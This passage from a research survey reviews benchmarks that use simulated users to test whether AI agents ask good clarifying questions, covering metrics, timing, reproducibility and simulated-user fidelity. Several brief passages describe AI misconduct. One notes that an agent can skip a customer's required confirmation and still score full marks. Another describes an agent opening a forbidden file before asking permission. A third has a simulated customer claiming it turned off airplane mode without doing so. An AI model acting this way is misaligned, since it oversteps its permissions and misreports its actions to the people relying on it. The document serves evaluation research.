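Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 250 queries of each kind. GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions most often on the fully vague queries, at 10.8%, but on only 1.6% of the intent-vague ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 8.4% and 8.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3.6% and 2.4%. None of the four open models exceeded 4% on either kind. Newer models have since replaced several of these. The rates also depend heavily on instructions, and these models had been told only that they were helpful assistants. When Zhang and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged questions, Qwen3.5-27B's rate on fully vague queries rose from 2% to 47%, but it also asked on 43% of the complete queries, which needed no clarification. The version they trained asked on 91% of the fully vague queries and 5% of the complete ones.

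The IAR figures for the untrained models are much less informative, because Zhang and colleagues calculate them only for conversations in which the model asked a clarifying question. Gemini scores 0.80 on fully vague queries, higher than GPT-5.4's 0.65, but its score comes from nine conversations.

Two graduate students checked 100 of the vague queries, and each judged that at least 96% of the intent-vague ones and all of the fully vague ones needed a clarifying question. But they saw the complete query next to the vague one, which makes it much easier to notice what is missing. Their answers show that the deleted details mattered, but not that a person who read only "Palo Alto Japanese food" would have asked about a private room.

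This method also guarantees that the simulated user can answer every question that matters, because the answers all come from text a real person typed. But many people who type "Palo Alto Japanese food" haven't thought about a budget yet. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can form during a conversation, and say they fixed them in advance to make the test reproducible.

MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark by Li and colleagues (2024), uses a similar arrangement. A model playing the doctor starts with a few basic facts about a patient and must decide whether to ask for more or commit to an answer. A second model plays the patient and has the full record. In one version, the patient can reply only by picking from a list of single facts drawn from that record.

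### Splitting the user in two

VagueBench's simulated user matches the agent's question to a hidden item and writes the reply in a single step, so it is hard to tell which part caused a mistake. Several benchmarks for agents that write database queries split this into two steps. A matcher first identifies which hidden item, if any, the question is about. A responder then writes the reply, ideally given only what the matcher selected.

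In *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the matcher sorts each question into one of three categories. The first is questions about ambiguities that the designers planted, such as what age "elderly people" means in a request. The responder answers these using a prepared piece of the reference query. The second is reasonable questions that the designers hadn't prepared for, such as how to format the output. For these, a program looks up the relevant part of the reference query. The third is requests for the solution, which the simulated user refuses.

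To test the split, Huo and colleagues collected 2,100 questions that human experts had labelled with the right category. Ordinary simulated users, which read and answer in one step, mishandled up to 67.4% of the questions they should have refused. The best two-stage user mishandled 2.7%. A language model judged the replies, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Huo and colleagues also model the user's patience as a limit on the number of questions. The agent may ask as many questions as the task has ambiguities, plus a few extra (three by default). For "list the top earners", which has two ambiguities, the agent could ask five questions. The agent can see how many questions it has left, although few real users would tell it this.

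Other two-stage designs differ in what each stage can see and what it can reveal. In *ABISS* (2026), several models see fragments of the reference query and vote on how relevant the question is. They then write the answer in plain language without seeing the full query. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) limits each reply to a single element of the query and adds a check that rewrites any reply containing database code. The user in *ARCS* (2026) answers only the first question in a message and tells the agent to ask one at a time, whereas VagueBench's user would answer them all. An agent that bundles its questions would therefore do well on VagueBench but waste turns on ARCS.

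### Role-play from a written brief

In the freest designs, the designer describes a situation and lets the model decide what to say. Ambig-SWE, a software engineering benchmark by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, gives the model less freedom than that. The coding agent receives a vague summary of a reported software problem. The model playing the user has the full report and answers from it in its own words, rather than releasing items one by one from a table.

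τ-bench goes further, and many later experiments build on it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulate customer service for an online shop and an airline, with 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders or reservations. The customer is a language model, originally GPT-4, with a short brief that the agent can't see. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

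One brief describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She should mention both requests together. If only one is possible, she prefers the one that saves her the most money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The brief adds that she is in debt, sad and "very brief". It thus contains her hidden information, her persona and one instruction about disclosure. The model generates the rest of her side of the conversation, determines when the conversation is finished and then sends a stop signal.

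The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange for each delivered order, so Mei can't have both. The agent has to work this out, tell her the two amounts, learn which she prefers and make the return. At the end, a program calculates the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first term is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, which for Mei means the figures 54.04 and 41.64. How the agent reached this result doesn't affect the score. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing the return without asking Mei to confirm it, and still receive full marks.

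For only one database to be correct, the brief must be unambiguous. If the brief didn't specify how the customer wants to pay, the model playing the customer might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and one of those runs would fail even if the agent made no mistakes. Yao and colleagues rewrote each brief until they found no ambiguity left, and ran every shop task more than 40 times to look for problems. As a result, the simulated customers have more precise preferences than most real customers do.

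Because the customer improvises, the same task can succeed on one run and fail on another. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at a task. If it succeeded in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, its estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row is 15/28, or about 54%. In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the estimated chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. This measure doesn't separate the agent's inconsistency from the simulated customer's.

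### Giving the user tools

τ-bench's customers can only talk. In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues added a telephone company whose customers also have a simulated phone. The agent can look up accounts and change services on the company's side, while only the customer can read the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode.

Suppose a customer reports having no mobile data because a program put the phone in airplane mode before the conversation started. The agent might ask the customer to check the status bar. The customer uses a tool to look, reports what it shows, and turns airplane mode off when the agent says to. Another program then checks whether the phone has a working connection. Barres and colleagues combined small faults like this into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 for the test. Some customers are comfortable with technology, some know very little about it, and the rest have no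 persona.

In τ-bench, the model playing the customer has to remember what its brief says and avoid inventing anything. In τ²-bench, much of the hidden information is the state of the customer's phone, which the customer learns only by looking when the agent asks, so the disclosure rule has less to control. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated user at a rate of 16% in the telephone tasks, including 6% that they classed as critical, compared with 40% and 12% in τ-bench's shop tasks. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the phone tools may not explain the whole difference.

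An agent succeeded around 20 percentage points more often when it controlled the simulated customer's phone itself than when it had to guide the customer. Most of this gap is probably due to the difficulty of giving instructions, but critical mistakes by the customer would also lower the agent's score.

### What tighter rules cost

Each design rewards a different way of asking. Suppose once more that the user wants the ten people with the highest base salary, and that the agent tries one of two messages. Applying each rule gives these replies:

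| Design | "How many people, and do bonuses count?" | "Is there anything else I should know?" |
|---|---|---|
| Full goal on request | The complete goal | The complete goal |
| VagueBench's rules | Both answers | Probably a stock reply, such as having no particular preference |
| One question at a time, as in *ARCS* | "Ten", and a request to ask one question at a time | Nothing useful |
| Free role-play | Probably both answers | Anything from "no" to the complete goal |

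A good human assistant might ask the open question in the last column, because it lets the user mention something the assistant hadn't thought of. Under strict matching rules, the question gets almost no information because it names no particular item, so an agent trained with such a user would learn to avoid it. The rules prevent an agent from collecting everything by asking the same empty question every time, but they separate good questions from bad ones more sharply than people do.

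Strict rules also make a simulated user easier to deal with than a real person. VagueBench's user never gives half an answer, changes the subject or refuses to explain. Zhang and colleagues say their results are therefore probably an upper bound on what an agent would achieve with real people.

Loosening the rules does not necessarily make a simulated user more lifelike, because the model may follow its own habits rather than act as a person would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 models playing τ-bench's customers with 451 people playing the same parts. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

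Huo and colleagues found signs that more control can even bring results closer to those from human users. They had human experts play the user for seven agents on 100 tasks, then compared the agents' success rates with those from simulated users. The correlation was 0.84 when GPT-4o played the user under the two-stage rules and 0.61 when it answered freely. With only seven agents, that difference could easily be due to chance. A real effect is still plausible, because a simulated user that sometimes gives away the solution helps the agents that ask for it, whereas a human expert would refuse.

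## Measuring the questions apart from the final result

Most benchmarks with simulated users report a success rate, the share of tasks whose final result passes the verifier. This rate depends on both how well the agent asks questions and how well it does the work. Given the request "list the top earners", one agent can ask exactly what it needs to know and then fail because it writes a faulty database query. Another can ask nothing, guess correctly that the user means the ten highest base salaries, and pass, which gives it the higher score.

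### Asking first, then solving

Ghoroghchian and colleagues separate the two abilities by dividing the agent in two. The asker talks to the simulated user but never writes a query, and the solver writes the query but can't ask anything. They call this the ask-then-solve protocol, and a run goes as follows:

1. The asker reads the request and either sends a question or stops.
2. The simulated user matches the question against a list of the request's ambiguities and replies. The test records which ambiguities the question resolved, but the asker never sees this record.
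3. The asker goes on until it chooses to stop or has used up its allowance of questions.
4. The solver reads the request and the dialogue and writes a query. The verifier runs it.

If two askers work with the same solver and the same simulated user, any real difference in their success rates comes from their dialogues. Two baselines help interpret those rates. In one, the asker asks nothing and the solver has to guess. In the other, a script asks "Could you clarify what exactly you mean by" each ambiguous term, so the solver gets an answer about all of them. If the solver still fails, better questions probably wouldn't have helped.

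The questions also get scores of their own. For a single conversation,

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{ambiguities resolved}}{\text{ambiguities on the list}}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\text{questions that resolved something new}}{\text{questions asked}}$$

Ghoroghchian and colleagues average precision and recall over many conversations. Precision is undefined when the agent asks nothing, so they leave those conversations out of its average. An agent that asked only one question in a hundred tasks would therefore have perfect precision if that question was good, so precision means little without recall.

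### Three agents and the top earners

The request "List the top earners" has two ambiguities and four equally likely readings. Suppose one agent never asks a question, another asks the two useful questions, and a third asks six questions, two of them useful. The last two columns show how often each agent would pass with a solver that never makes mistakes and with one that writes a correct query 80% of the time when it has the right reading.

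| Agent | Recall | Precision | Success, perfect solver | Success, 80% solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | undefined | 25% | 20% |
| Two questions, both useful | 1 | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| Six questions, two useful | 1 | 1/3 | 100% | 80% |

With the solver that is right 80% of the time, the two-question agent fails one run in five even though it asks perfectly, and the silent agent passes one run in five by luck. The success rate doesn't distinguish between the two agents that ask questions. A very weak solver would make it hard to tell any of the agents apart. If the solver were right only 10% of the time, perfect questions would raise the success rate from 2.5% to 10%.

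In their experiments, Ghoroghchian and colleagues would have stopped the six-question agent after four questions, because they allow only two more questions than there are ambiguities. If both useful questions had been among those four, the agent's precision would have been 1/2.

### Results on six datasets

AmbiTab, the benchmark suite that Ghoroghchian and colleagues built around this protocol, has 8,380 tasks in six datasets adapted from earlier ones. In the main experiment, the asker was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the solver was a larger model specialised in code. A program simulated the user by matching the words of each question to the list and returning stored answers.

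| Dataset | What the request leaves open | Success without questions | Success with the asker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Which of several readings a rewritten request has | 26.3% | 66.7% | 74.9% | 33.0% |
| EW-Bird | Background hints that came with the original task | 48.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 34.7% |
| BIRD-Interact | Ambiguities planted by the original designers | 7.9% | 9.7% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
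| Ambrosia | Which of several annotated readings applies | 22.2% | 35.0% | 71.7% | 24.0% |
| AmbiQT | Which of two similar columns to use | 33.5% | 56.3% | 58.3% | 19.5% |
| TACO | Which table or value to use | 23.9% | 72.8% | 85.1% | 29.1% |

On Bird, clarifying everything raised success to 86.2%, and the asker achieved about two thirds of that improvement. Success was much lower on BIRD-Interact, mainly because the solver couldn't write the complicated queries these tasks need. The asker resolved more than half of the ambiguities, but even clarifying all of them raised success only to 10.1%. Anyone who looked only at the success rate might have concluded that asking was useless there.

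The low precision was largely due to the prompt. The default prompt had the asker list every term that might be ambiguous and keep a ledger of which ones it had resolved. A plainer prompt to ask about anything unclear raised average precision from 28.7% to 65.9% but lowered recall from 69.9% to 61.3%. A third version used a checklist but kept the dialogue as an ordinary chat. Its success rate (52.3% against 52.2%) and recall (69.1% against 69.9%) were almost the same as the ledger version's, but its precision was twice as high. A user would have answered far fewer pointless questions with the third version, a difference the success rate alone would not have shown.

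Ghoroghchian and colleagues also trained the asker with a reward that combines precision and recall. Averaged over the six datasets, excluding the training tasks, recall rose from 68.4% to 77.4%, precision from 28.2% to 31.8% and success from 50.4% to 54.6%. On BIRD-Interact, recall rose by more than seven points while success stayed at 9.7%. A reward for correct queries produced smaller gains, perhaps because a good question then goes unrewarded whenever the solver fails. They trained only one asker with each combination of reward and simulated user, so the comparison is tentative.

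All these scores depend on the simulated user crediting the right ambiguities. Ghoroghchian and colleagues test for undeserved credit as one form of leakage.

### The price of a needless question

An agent can reach high recall by asking about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) discourages this with a score called Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall by the same formula as VagueBench's coverage F1. If a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall is 44%.

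HiL-Bench has 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five "blockers", pieces of information that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. A language model compares each of the agent's questions with the blockers and returns either a stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". Many blockers appear only after the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of those in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it saw only the task description. To make lucky guesses rare, Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking.

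Their precision is more lenient than AmbiTab's in that it counts every question about a blocker, even a blocker the agent has already resolved. An agent that asked "How many people?" twice would have a precision of 1 under this definition and 1/2 under AmbiTab's.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 35% when it had to ask, and it found almost as many of the blockers as Claude (59% against 61%). However, only 36% of its questions were relevant, compared with 54% of Claude's. GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were relevant as often as Claude's, but it found just 14% of the blockers and solved 5% of the tasks.

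Those models date from early 2026, and newer ones do much better. By early December, the top three entries on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, scored between 76 and 80. The ranked list doesn't include the name of the metric, but the scores look like task success rather than Ask-F1. If so, they show that the newer agents get the information they need, but not how many needless questions they ask.

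How much an agent asks also depends on its prompt and its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. A score for asking therefore describes the model, harness and prompt together. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told coding agents that they must ask questions and would fail if they didn't. The Codex harness with GPT-5.5 went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and its success rate within three attempts rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 asked only 0.9 more questions, and its success rate reached 12%.

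Ask-F1 also fixes the relative weight of missed and needless questions, and that weighting may not suit the task. Suppose one agent asks four questions about the top earners, two of them useful, and another asks a single useful question and then guesses. The first agent has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2, and the second has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1, so both have an Ask-F1 of 0.67. But with a perfect solver, the first agent always returns the right list and the second returns it half the time. Most users would put up with two extra questions to avoid a wrong result, especially if the task were to delete files rather than list names. When Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask questions, they used a different weighting, adding 0.3 to its reward for each useful question and subtracting 0.1 for each needless one.

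### What the agent could have worked out

A question that would be reasonable from a stranger can be irritating from an assistant that has the user's records. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 phone tasks built around this distinction. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events from an invented user's life, such as restaurant bookings and payments, and can question a simulated version of that user. Every detail missing from a request is either inferable from the log or "ask-only". If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log identifies the restaurant, but only the user knows the time and party size.

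Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent obtains by asking. Precision is the share of the agent's requests that obtain a new ask-only detail, so asking which restaurant the user means or asking about the time twice lowers it. A judge first splits each message into separate requests, so an agent can't have five questions counted as one. Ning and colleagues also tried to choose answers that differ from the app's default settings, so that an agent rarely succeeds by leaving them unchanged.

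The seven agents tested rarely asked the user anything. Tasks contained an average of 0.89 ask-only details, but the agents contacted the user only 0.08 to 0.35 times per task. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions, yet its success rate was 47.7%, the highest of the seven. It also had the best recall, finding 44% of the ask-only details. In one failure, an agent told to book a round trip kept the dates the app had filled in instead of asking the user which dates they wanted. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so they seem to notice an obstacle more readily than an open choice.

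Adding a compulsory clarification phase before the task raised Claude Sonnet 5's recall from 25.7% to 85.0% and its success rate from 39.2% to 53.8%, but lowered its precision from 60.4% to 42.5%. Agents given more of the log asked fewer needless questions but were no better at finding the details they could get only by asking. Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% with none of the log to 21.2% with all of it.

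The division into inferable and ask-only details is stricter than real life. A human assistant might well ask "The usual place?" before paying a deposit, and many employers would appreciate it. iPrefBench would count the question as a needless request because it gives no credit for confirming something the agent has probably inferred correctly.

### When the question comes

Precision and recall score a question the same whether the agent asks it early or late in a task. This doesn't matter in AmbiTab, where all the questions come before the solver begins, but it matters for agents that ask while they work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They disabled the agent's question tool and inserted a message with the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally takes. The experiment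 covered 84 underspecified tasks from three benchmarks, with three or four models on each.

The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with software tools. The figures are the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| Missing information | Supplied at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
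| The goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| An input, such as which data to use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal early helped almost as much as having it from the start, but learning it 70% of the way through didn't help at all. Late information about inputs appears to have done slight harm, which led Gulati and colleagues to suggest that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Their other results don't support such a general claim. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still scored 0.71, against 0.46 without it. The groups were also small, and the MCP-Atlas figures for goals come from only 18 combinations of task and model.

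In 300 further sessions, the agents could ask whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude asked less often than GPT-5.2 but succeeded more often, in 11% of its sessions compared with 3%. Claude may have asked better questions or been better suited to those tasks, and the comparison can't separate the two because it changes both.

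### Crediting a question without answering it

Gulati and colleagues' main experiment needed no simulated user, because the information arrived whether or not the agent asked for it. *AM-Bench* also does without one, but keeps the agent's decision to ask. Huang and colleagues give any run that asks the agent's average result with complete instructions, so each run's adjusted score is

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F$$

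C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 if it didn't, J is the run's actual result, and F is the average over three runs with complete instructions.

AM-Bench gives this credit so that the completeness of a simulated user's replies doesn't affect the comparison between agents. But the credit assumes that the agent asks about everything unclear and gets a perfect answer. Suppose an agent passes two thirds of the time when the request is complete, and it asks how many top earners to include but not whether bonuses count. AM-Bench would give it 2/3. With a real answer, the agent would still have to guess between two readings, so its chance of passing would be only 1/3.

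The method also assumes that the agent does as well after a late answer as it would with the information from the start. The MCP-Atlas results show that this assumption can be far wrong when the goal is missing. The adjusted score also ignores anything the agent did before asking, so an agent that opens a forbidden file and then requests permission loses no points for opening it. Huang and colleagues state these assumptions and present the results as estimates of what clarification could achieve.

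The assumptions have a large effect on the results. The credit raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing and from 25.0% to 31.6% when it was ambiguous, so the missing-goal condition, which had been harder, appeared easier. The credit also changed the ranking of harnesses. NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs, and the other three did so in about 10%. NullClaw trailed Codex by 2.3 points before the credit and led it by 6.4 points afterwards. A real lead of that size would require NullClaw's questions to be nearly as good as the formula assumes, which AM-Bench doesn't test.

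A more direct way to value a question is to let the agent continue both with and without the answer. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs several continuations of each kind from the same point in a conversation and takes the difference between their average results as the question's value. If an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline, asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't improve the choice, so the question's value is zero. Asking when the user has to arrive may show which flight to choose. This comparison needs someone to answer the same question repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, which is easy for a simulated user and almost impossible for a person.

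## Whether a test with a simulated user repeats

The second premise in the argument for simulated users is that a test can be rerun with the same result. At least one rerun came very close. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a rerun of τ²-bench's shop tasks with GPT-5 as the agent and a fixed version of GPT-4.1 as the customer. GPT-5 completed 82.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.6% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The CV* for these two scores is about 1.1, roughly as close as the best human rerun in the ReproNLP series. The close match was partly luck, because the rerun's standard error was 3.6 points, so another attempt could easily have differed more.

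That rerun kept the same model in the customer's role. Two runs of a test can differ because the models choose their words at random, someone has changed the simulated user's prompt or settings, a different model plays the user, or the company hosting the original model has withdrawn it.

### Chance

A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely candidate, but the same input can still give different outputs. The computers running the model handle many requests together and split up the arithmetic, which changes how numbers are rounded, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied candidates is the most likely.

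Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary between repeated runs. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, temperature and harness ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and setting the temperature to 0 did not make the runs more alike. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then led to different solutions.

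These agents worked without a user. A simulated user adds a second model whose wording varies between runs, and each of its replies changes what the agent reads next.

Small benchmarks suffer most from chance. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of N tasks and attempts each task m times, the standard error of its success rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Nm}}$$

τ-bench's airline set has 50 tasks. If an agent had an even chance of passing each one, its score from a single run would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and averaging four runs would halve that. The real error is somewhat smaller because agents nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail others, but a two-point lead after one run would still be very weak evidence that one agent is better.

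Repeating a test with a simulated user is cheap. Barres and colleagues ran every τ²-bench task four times, and one pass through all three sets of tasks cost about $40 with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the simulated user. All four passes would cost about $160, less than a third of the cost of 100 conversations with people at Dou and colleagues' rates.

### Who gets the blame in pass^k

Yao and colleagues use this variation to measure pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. In τ-bench, they set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so that the customer would word the same request differently each time.

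Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, and we want its chance of succeeding four times out of four. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{6}{4} \Big/ \binom{8}{4} = \frac{15}{70} \approx 0.21$$

Simply raising 6/8 to the fourth power, which gives 0.32, would overestimate on average, because a lucky record raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The benchmark's overall score is the average of the per-task estimates.

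The formula counts a failed attempt against the agent even when the simulated customer caused the failure. Barres and colleagues found a 12% rate of critical customer errors in the shop dialogues. If the customer spoiled 12% of the attempts at every task, a flawless agent would succeed on 88% of single attempts, but its pass^8 would be 0.88^8, or about 36%. If the customer instead spoiled every attempt at the same 12% of tasks and no others, pass^8 would stay at 88%. The actual pattern of errors probably lies between these two cases, so a low pass^8 doesn't measure the agent's consistency alone.

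Yao and colleagues partly answer this. They read 40 failed shop dialogues and attributed 36 to the agent and the other four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's brief, which they then fixed. They add that real customers vary in skill and knowledge, and that a good agent should cope with them. This is a fair defence when the simulated customer rambles or gives details in an odd order, but it doesn't cover one that forgets its brief and asks for the wrong item. A real customer who did that would at least receive the item they had asked for, whereas the verifier still compares the result with the original brief.

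### A different prompt or a different model

Small changes to the prompt may affect how a simulated user behaves. *BizAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on 50 business tasks, such as paying suppliers, in which a simulated customer answers questions and approves transactions. The first version of the customer's prompt told it to make one change at a time, but on four tasks it approved several transactions at once or kept using its tools without reporting back to the agent. These violations disappeared after a revised prompt specified when to hand over control. The evidence is weak, because even if the prompt made no difference, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight.

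Extra software around the model can matter too. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) has coding agents talk to a simulated user, and a separate step revises the user's messages. Human raters found no fault with the user in 97.5% of dialogues with this step and 82.5% without it. The step especially helped keep users within the limits of their situation, for example by stopping them from claiming to have run code.

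Changing the model has larger effects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives τ-bench shop results for three agents with each of two models as the customer, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | GPT-4o as the customer | GPT-4.1 as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 22.6% | 23.5% |

The new customer raised the mini model's score most, which cut GPT-4.1's lead over it from 12.2 points to 8.2. Comparing scores from different columns could reverse a ranking. An earlier OpenAI model, o1, scored 70.8% with GPT-4o as the customer, which is higher than GPT-4.1's score in the first column but not the one in the second.

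OpenAI says the scores are higher because GPT-4.1 follows instructions better and so plays the customer better. It believes these scores show the agents' true performance. That may be right here, but agents can also score higher because the customer has become easier to serve.

Other experiments differ on how much the user model matters. *Lost in Simulation* found a spread of nearly nine points across four user models. *BizAgentBench* also compared four, and the agent's success rate ranged only from 30.7% to 36.0%. With 150 attempts per user model, chance alone could produce a spread that large, so the result isn't evidence of a real difference, but it doesn't rule out a difference of several points.

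Rankings may change less than scores when the simulated user changes. *TRACE Bench* (2026), which tests how well models play assigned roles, scored six models with each of three simulated users. One model's score changed by almost six points, but the ranking of the six models stayed the same. However, the simulated users had been screened, and all three could follow the benchmark's procedure reliably. The ranking might be less stable with a simulated user that often forgets its role.

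### When the original user no longer exists

Yao and colleagues' simulated customer was gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 that ran only on hosted servers. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models due for retirement, gives the shutdown date as 23 October 2026. A later version of the list gives 14 January 2027, three months after the retirement was announced, as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-4.1 that simulated the customers in τ²-bench. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the original experiment through OpenAI's standard service, however carefully its designers documented it.

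OpenAI recommends newer models as replacements. Replacing the model that simulates the customer creates a new test, so its scores shouldn't go in the same table as the old ones, even though the recommendation is good advice for most software. Designers can avoid this problem by using a model whose files anyone can download and keep, because no company can then withdraw it. Results will still vary somewhat by chance.

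### One agent and seven simulated users

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) isolated the simulated user's influence by changing only the model that played the user. GPT-5.5 was always the agent. Seven models each played the user once, at temperature 1, in the same 375 tasks from the τ-bench family: 114 phone-support, 50 airline, 114 shop and 97 banking tasks.

They also scored the simulated user. The user in each task has a private brief and a set of general guidelines, which tell it, among other things, to wait until the agent asks before giving information. Claude Opus 4.8 turned these instructions into four to eight yes-or-no criteria per task and had to quote the passage each one was based on. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude then graded the dialogues without knowing which model had played the user. A user could pass even if the agent failed its task.

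Jain and Sandhu call the result the User Fidelity Score, or UFS. It measures role adherence:

$$\text{UFS} = \frac{\text{dialogues in which the user meets every criterion that applies}}{\text{dialogues graded}}$$

UFS is thus the share of dialogues in which the simulated user breaks none of its instructions. A user that meets each of six criteria 95% of the time would score only about 74% if its lapses were independent.

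| Model playing the user | Agent's mean reward | Role adherence | Agent's reward, phone tasks | Role adherence, phone tasks | User's cost per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.711 | 5.6¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.947 | 0.474 | 18.4¢ |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.895 | 0.254 | 2.5¢ |
| Gemma 31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.912 | 0.781 | 1.8¢ |
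| Gemma 26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.588 | 1.5¢ |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.6¢ |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.895 | 0.325 | 1.4¢ |

(The means give the four sets of tasks equal weight.)

The agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which of seven models played the user. Each model played each task only once, but if the seven were equivalent, chance would rarely separate the best from the worst by more than about ten points, so most of this 15-point gap is probably real. The reward varied much more in the shop tasks, from 0.588 to 0.886, than in the banking tasks, which GPT-5.5 usually failed and where the range was 0.412 to 0.458.

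A higher reward did not reliably indicate a more faithful simulated user. The agent earned a higher reward with Qwen than with Gemma 31B, although Qwen broke its instructions in 39% of dialogues and Gemma 31B in about 16%. On the phone tasks, the agent earned the same reward with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini, but Claude stuck to its role in fewer than half of the dialogues and GPT-4.1 mini in almost three quarters. Price was also a poor guide to faithfulness, since Claude cost about ten times as much as Gemma 31B but followed instructions less often.

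Across all the tasks, the simulated user broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the dialogues in which the agent succeeded. In one of them, a customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool to do so, and the phone stayed in airplane mode.

### The breach that the reward doesn't detect

The most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it, which Jain and Sandhu recorded 480 times. In one phone-support dialogue, the simulated customer opened with its name and phone number, so the agent had no reason to ask for either. Simulated users strayed from their goals 134 times, for instance by stopping early or accepting an outcome that the brief ruled out.

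Jain and Sandhu measured how each kind of breach affected the reward by comparing dialogues with and without it, keeping the user model and the set of tasks the same. On average, the agent's success rate fell by 51.5 points when the user strayed from its goal, but by only 4.3 points when the user disclosed something early. The median effect of early disclosure was a small increase.

Among successful dialogues, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user had disclosed something early, and the direction was the same for all seven user models. Jain and Sandhu treat the disclosure as the cause, but they did not assign it at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of tasks in which users tend to say too much. Still, disclosure probably has some effect, since an agent rarely needs to ask for a phone number the user has already given.

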